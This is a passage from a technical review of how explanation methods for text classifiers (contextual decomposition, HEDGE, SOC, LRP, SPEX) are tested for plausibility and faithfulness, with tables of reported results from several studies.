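The researchers who ran each of these studies had also developed one of the methods it tested. Two of the studies came from the same research group and used graduate students as participants. These students know what a classifier is and may read a tree of coloured phrases more easily than a restaurant owner who wants to know why a program rated a review as negative.

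### Guessing what the model predicted

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE with a more direct task. The test used 100 film reviews from IMDB, a collection with longer texts than SST. Nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the reviews together with the highest-scoring word or phrase from each method, limited to five words. They had to guess from that phrase whether the LSTM had classified the review as positive or negative, or say that they couldn't tell.

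| Method | Share of guesses that matched the LSTM |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Occlusion | 0.82 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.78 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

Two other variants of Shapley values scored 0.75 and 0.73. ACD came second to last, behind occlusion and LIME, which score single words. That is a poor result for a method meant to find important phrases, though the five-word limit may have hurt ACD, because Chen and colleagues say that both ACD and HEDGE can produce very long top phrases.

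Even HEDGE's score of 0.89 is only slightly higher than workers could have reached without the explanations. They could see the review, and the LSTM classified 87% of reviews correctly, so someone who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would have matched the LSTM about 87% of the time. For BERT, the same strategy would have matched the model 97% of the time, but the workers who went by HEDGE's phrases managed only 75%. Chen and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between a model's accuracy and its interpretability. It could also mean that a five-word phrase is a worse guide to an accurate model's predictions than the review itself. A control group that saw only the reviews would have shown whether the phrases helped.

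## Do the scores describe what the model computes?

Human labels and trust rankings mostly measure plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks right to people. Faithfulness is whether the explanation describes what the network computes. An explanation can be faithful but implausible when the network gets a phrase's sentiment wrong. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, examined an LSTM that misclassified the review "it never fails to engage us". They suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed "never". If so, a faithful score for "never fails" would be negative, although readers would call the phrase favourable.

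The argument against relying on human labels has three steps:

1. A faithful score describes how the network treats a phrase.
2. Networks treat some phrases differently from people.
3. For those phrases a faithful score disagrees with the human label, and a score that agrees with the label is unfaithful.

Agreement with labels therefore can't show by itself that the scores are faithful to the model. Scores copied from SST's labels would correlate perfectly with those labels, but they would mislead most when the network is wrong, which is when people most need an explanation.

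The two properties are easy to confuse when judging examples. Chen and colleagues show a negative review that their LSTM classified as positive, and they fault ACD for giving the words "bravura" and "emptiness" the wrong polarities. But because the LSTM misclassified the review, the words' usual meanings are a poor guide to how it used them.

Human labels still provide some evidence, because an accurate network's outputs usually match them. Suppose a network's outputs match the labels on 92% of phrases, but a method's scores have the correct sign on only 60%. The scores are wrong on 40% of phrases, and the network's own errors can explain at most 8 percentage points of that, so the scores contradict the network on at least 32% of phrases.

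This reply is persuasive for CD's low phrase correlation on BERT, but it depends on how accurately the network classifies phrases within sentences. The 92% accuracy that Jin and colleagues reported for BERT is for whole reviews. SOC provides some of the missing evidence. It uses only the network's outputs, and its scores matched the labels far better than CD's, so BERT probably does treat most phrases roughly as people do.

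Scores can also be compared with predictions the network has already made. Arras and colleagues used the LSTM's own predictions to build two- and three-word phrases, so they knew how it classified each word and the whole phrase before they looked at any scores. In 213 phrases such as "not good", the negation had an average score of 2.5 in favour of the negative class, and the sentiment word had an average of −1.4, which counts against that class. They ran this test only on the method that had done best in their other tests, which wasn't CD.

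### Sums with known answers

In one of those other tests, the task determines the right scores. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each step has two slots. The two relevant numbers are in the first slot of their steps, and every other step has an irrelevant number in the second. If the relevant numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, a network that subtracts should output 0.3, and a good explanation should give them scores of 0.9 and −0.6 and every other input a score of zero.

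The researchers trained 50 networks for each task, each with a single hidden unit. The networks learned from sequences of 4 to 10 steps and solved new ones of 13 or 14 steps almost perfectly. On addition, CD was nearly flawless. Its scores had a correlation above 0.999 with both numbers, and almost none of the total went to other steps. On subtraction it failed:

| Method, on subtraction | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of total score on the two numbers |
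|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| LRP, all credit to content | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| CD | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. When a gate multiplies some content, the variant shown here assigns all the credit to the content.

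CD's correlation with the first number had the wrong sign on average, but it varied a lot between networks. Arras and colleagues suggest that CD's linearisation was inaccurate because the gates were close to their limits. The shares CD assigns always add up to the gate's value, so any inaccuracy must be in how CD divides that value.

CD's sorting rule may be the larger problem. An LSTM can add numbers in any order, but to subtract, it must record the first number's appearance in its hidden state and process the second number differently as a result. The 2018 rule assigns such interactions between a phrase and its context to the rest, so it removes the interaction that turns addition into subtraction. The results for LRP fit this explanation. Three other variants, which give part of the credit to the gate, also failed on subtraction, with no correlation above 0.29 in absolute value. The generalised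 CD of Jumelet and colleagues, which lets a phrase keep its content when the context controls the gate, might well do better.

One could defend CD as meant only to measure what a number contributes by itself. This defence is fair for the second number, which would look like a first number if it stood alone, but less convincing for the first, since no relevant number comes before it. In any case, someone who reads the score as the number's effect on the output would be badly misled.

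The main objection to the test is that the known answer belongs to the task, and the network may reach the right output in another way. The occlusion results are weak evidence for this. Blanking the irrelevant steps changed the output considerably, accounting for about three quarters of occlusion's total score. The networks may have relied on these steps, or they may have reacted to the blanks, which they had never seen in training. Still, two methods recovered the expected answer almost exactly on the same networks, so the networks alone probably don't explain CD's failure.

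A network with one hidden unit is also much simpler than a sentiment classifier. Arras and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, so a method that fails it shouldn't be trusted on harder problems. That seems a little strong for CD, since film reviews may contain fewer cases where the answer depends entirely on word order. But the result is a serious warning for negation, where one word also determines how the network should use another.

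### Deleting the words with the highest scores

Deletion tests use real reviews and need no known answer. If a score identifies the words that a prediction depends on, deleting the highest-scoring words should change the prediction more than deleting other words.

Arras and colleagues ran such a test on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts SST sentences into five classes. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences that were at least ten words long. In correctly classified sentences, they removed the words with the highest scores for the true class and measured how far accuracy fell. In misclassified sentences, they removed the words with the lowest scores for the true class, which should correct some of the mistakes. The table rescales the results so that random deletion gets 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in probability, gets 100.

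| Method | Accuracy lost on correct sentences | Accuracy gained on misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, all credit to content | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, measured on the logit | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |

CD is good at finding the words that support a correct prediction, but worse at finding those that caused a wrong one. Occlusion is the benchmark here because its scores come from almost the same operation as the test. A method could describe the network well in some other respect and still score below 100.

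Chen and colleagues deleted the top 20% of words and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. They tested CD only on LSTMs, one trained on SST and one on the longer IMDB reviews. They used a sample of 2,000 IMDB reviews.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.783 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.450 | 0.757 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.764 |
| Occlusion | 0.441 | 0.630 |
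| CD | 0.384 | 0.495 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.542 |

Two other variants of Shapley values came close to occlusion on both datasets, so CD ranked seventh of eight methods on SST and last on IMDB. Its ranks were the same when the researchers replaced words with padding instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues write that CD did worst at identifying important words, but that is true only on IMDB.

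The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. On SST, CD's drop in probability was 87% of occlusion's, a modest shortfall in both experiments. On IMDB, it was only 79%. One possible reason is that the constant bias share of the forget gate can shrink the scores of words near the start of a long text, though neither study tested this.

Occlusion depends on the context even more directly than CD does, yet it did better. The table therefore doesn't support Chen and colleagues' reading that CD's result confirms the weakness Jin and colleagues had found, that the context affects CD's scores. HEDGE, which did best, scores a word by feeding it to the classifier without the other words. The first CD paper lacked this simple baseline, which here beat CD on both datasets.

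Deleting words leaves texts unlike those in the training data. When a review loses a fifth of its words, including all the most opinionated ones, the probability may fall partly because the network reacts oddly to the broken text. Arras and colleagues partly controlled for this by also deleting words at random, which damages the sentence too, and CD did far better than random deletion. Chen and colleagues' main comparison has no random baseline.

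CD also isn't designed to predict the effect of deleting words. Its positive score for "my favorite" in "used to be my favorite" would count as an error if deleting those words made the output more positive, even if the score correctly describes the contribution it is meant to measure. A low result therefore shows that CD predicts the effect of deletion poorly, but not that its scores describe nothing in the network.

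Both tests also concern single words, while CD's main appeal is its phrase scores. Chen and colleagues tested phrases from ACD's trees with a measure they call the cohesion score. They took the highest-scoring phrase out of a review, put its words back one by one at random positions, and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They averaged the drop over 100 such shuffles per review. If the network relies on how the words in the phrase combine, scattering them should reduce the probability.

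For the LSTM, the average drop on SST was 0.015 with ACD's phrases and 0.020 with HEDGE's. On IMDB, the drops were 0.038 and 0.050. All of these drops are small, as are the differences between the methods. With HEDGE's phrases from BERT, the drop on SST was 0.124, so the LSTM's predictions seem to have depended much less on word order than BERT's, which left little effect for the test to detect. The measure also doesn't correct for phrase length, and moving eight words disturbs a sentence more than moving two.

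### Training against a score

Another approach is to change the score and see whether the network's behaviour changes with it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, added a penalty on CD scores to the training of a network. The group includes Murdoch and Yu, two of the inventors of CD. The network learns the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \rVert_1 \Big]$$

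The first term is the ordinary loss, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct class $y_i$ of text $x_i$. The second measures how far the CD score of a group of words $S$ is from a target $e_{i,S}$ that the user supplies, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. To make a network ignore a word, the user sets the word's target to zero. (The paper adds that a softmax first turns the CD scores into probabilities. A word without influence would then have equal values for all classes, not zeros, and the paper doesn't explain how the zero target fits with this.)

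CD suits this use because it computes its scores in a forward pass, so ordinary training can adjust the weights to change them. By contrast, a penalty on gradients requires second derivatives.

Rieger and colleagues planted misleading words in SST's training reviews in three ways. First, they inserted "text" at a random place in every positive review and "video" in every negative one. Second, they swapped "the" and "a" so that each article appeared in only one class, which affected 27% of the reviews. Third, they did the same with "he" and "she", which occur in about 2% of reviews, producing sentences such as "pacino is the best she's been in years". They trained LSTMs with and without the penalty and tested them on reviews without the planted pattern. For the pronoun version, they tested only on reviews that contained "he" or "she".

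| Planted words | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" and "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" and "she" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The gains are much larger than the reported variation, which is at most six points. If CD's score for "text" were unrelated to how the network used the word, pushing the score to zero should not have made the network rely on the word less. The experiment is therefore evidence that the score tracks something the network uses, and this evidence does not depend on human opinions about the word.

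But the evidence only covers whether a word matters at all. A network can meet the target by ignoring the word's vector, in which case any sensible score would also be zero. A method could pass this test and still get the size of the score wrong for every word the network does use. The experiments also penalised single words, so they don't test whether CD scores phrases like "not good" correctly.

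The penalty didn't fully repair the networks either. Chen and colleagues' LSTM, trained on normal reviews, reached 84.2% on SST. If these networks could have reached roughly the same accuracy, the penalty recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy for "text" and "video" and two fifths for the articles. CD's definition may explain part of the shortfall. The phrase part leaves out every product of a planted word with other words, so the penalty doesn't directly discourage the network from using "text" in combination with its neighbours.

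Rieger and colleagues tested no other penalty on SST, so CD may not have been essential to the result. In their experiments with images of digits, other penalties matched CD in one case but not in another. In the first, a grey patch in a corner revealed the digit during training. The CD penalty raised the network's test accuracy from 60.1% to 97.2%, and two penalties based on gradients reached 99.0% and 97.8%. In the second, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test images had inverted colours. The researchers penalised the scores of single pixels to make the network rely on shapes instead. Only the CD penalty helped, and it raised accuracy to just 31.0%, where guessing would give 10%.

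Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) included a simpler method for comparison in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They trained BERT to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab and found that it reacted too strongly to words for groups of people, such as "muslim" and "black". They then penalised the squared SOC scores of 25 such words. To measure false alarms, they used 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words, which they assumed were free of hate speech.

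| Training | F1 score on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group words removed from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, weak | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, strong | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The occlusion penalty reduced false alarms about as much as the strong SOC penalty. Its F1 score was 2.5 points lower, but both F1 scores varied by about three points over ten training runs, so the advantage of SOC isn't certain. On a second collection, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the two penalties gave the same accuracy on news articles, 95.4%. So a useful change in behaviour doesn't show which score is faithful. Kennedy and colleagues also report that words such as "muslim" fell far down the ranking of SOC scores after training, but this isn't evidence for SOC, because the training had pushed those scores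 down.

### Interaction scores for large language models

Recent work has moved from LSTMs to larger models and tests interactions more directly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs, which can be words, sentences or parts of an image. It masks different sets of inputs, records the model's output each time, and fits a formula that predicts the output from which inputs were masked. Unlike CD, it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

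The formula uses a Fourier transform for lists of zeros and ones. Let $m$ be such a list, with a 1 for each input that stays visible, and let $k$ mark a set of inputs in the same way. The output is then

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m, k \rangle} F(k)$$

The exponent counts how many inputs in the set $k$ are visible, so the sign depends on whether that number is even or odd. A large $F(k)$ means that the set matters as a combination. In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", suppose that the positive logit is 2 with "never" and "fails" both visible, −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails", and 0 with neither. The coefficient for the pair is (2 + 1 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1.25, a quarter of the game-theoretic interaction that Jin and colleagues used. (The logits are invented.)

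A text of 1,000 words contains about 166 million sets of three words, far too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and chooses its masks using an error-correcting code. Such codes recover messages from noisy signals, and here the important combinations correspond to the message. With the paper's settings, this takes roughly 38,000 runs of the model for 1,000 inputs, which is feasible but computationally demanding. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes a successor, ProxySPEX, that reaches similar faithfulness with a tenth of the runs.

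Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by how well the formula predicts the output for 10,000 new random masks:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{f} - f \rVert^2}{\lVert f - \bar{f} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the prediction and $\bar{f}$ is the average output. A perfect formula gets 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0. This measure is stricter than deleting the top few words, because the explanation has to predict the size of every change. The tests ran DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews and a three-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of questions about longer texts. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score each input separately.

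Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with LIME, SHAP and a related word-scoring method, and with three game-theoretic interaction scores, but not with CD. They mention the CD-T paper only as related work. Including CD would take an extra step, because it scores one complete text and makes no predictions for masked versions. One could add up CD's word and interaction scores for the visible words, but a poor result might then be due to the adding up as much as to CD.

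The objection about unnatural inputs applies more strongly here than to ordinary deletion. If each word has an even chance of being masked, a 1,000-word review nearly always loses between 450 and 550 words. An explanation could predict the model's response to such fragments very well and still fail to describe what the model does with the intact review.

Sanchez and Yu also grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence, from basic accuracy to experiments that confirm a method's findings in the real world. They rate the evidence for CD-T as partial on the first four levels and missing on the fifth, and the evidence for SPEX as partial on three levels and missing on the other two. Yu helped develop both methods, so the grades don't come from a hostile reviewer, but they are a judgement of existing studies rather than a new test.

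Part of CD-T's rating comes from a test on a BERT model that reads pathology reports and classifies the severity of prostate cancer. CD-T selected a group of attention heads, and the explanation highlighted the words those heads attended to most. Urologists reviewed these words and found them relevant to the diagnosis. Their review tested the explanation's plausibility and didn't involve phrase scores.
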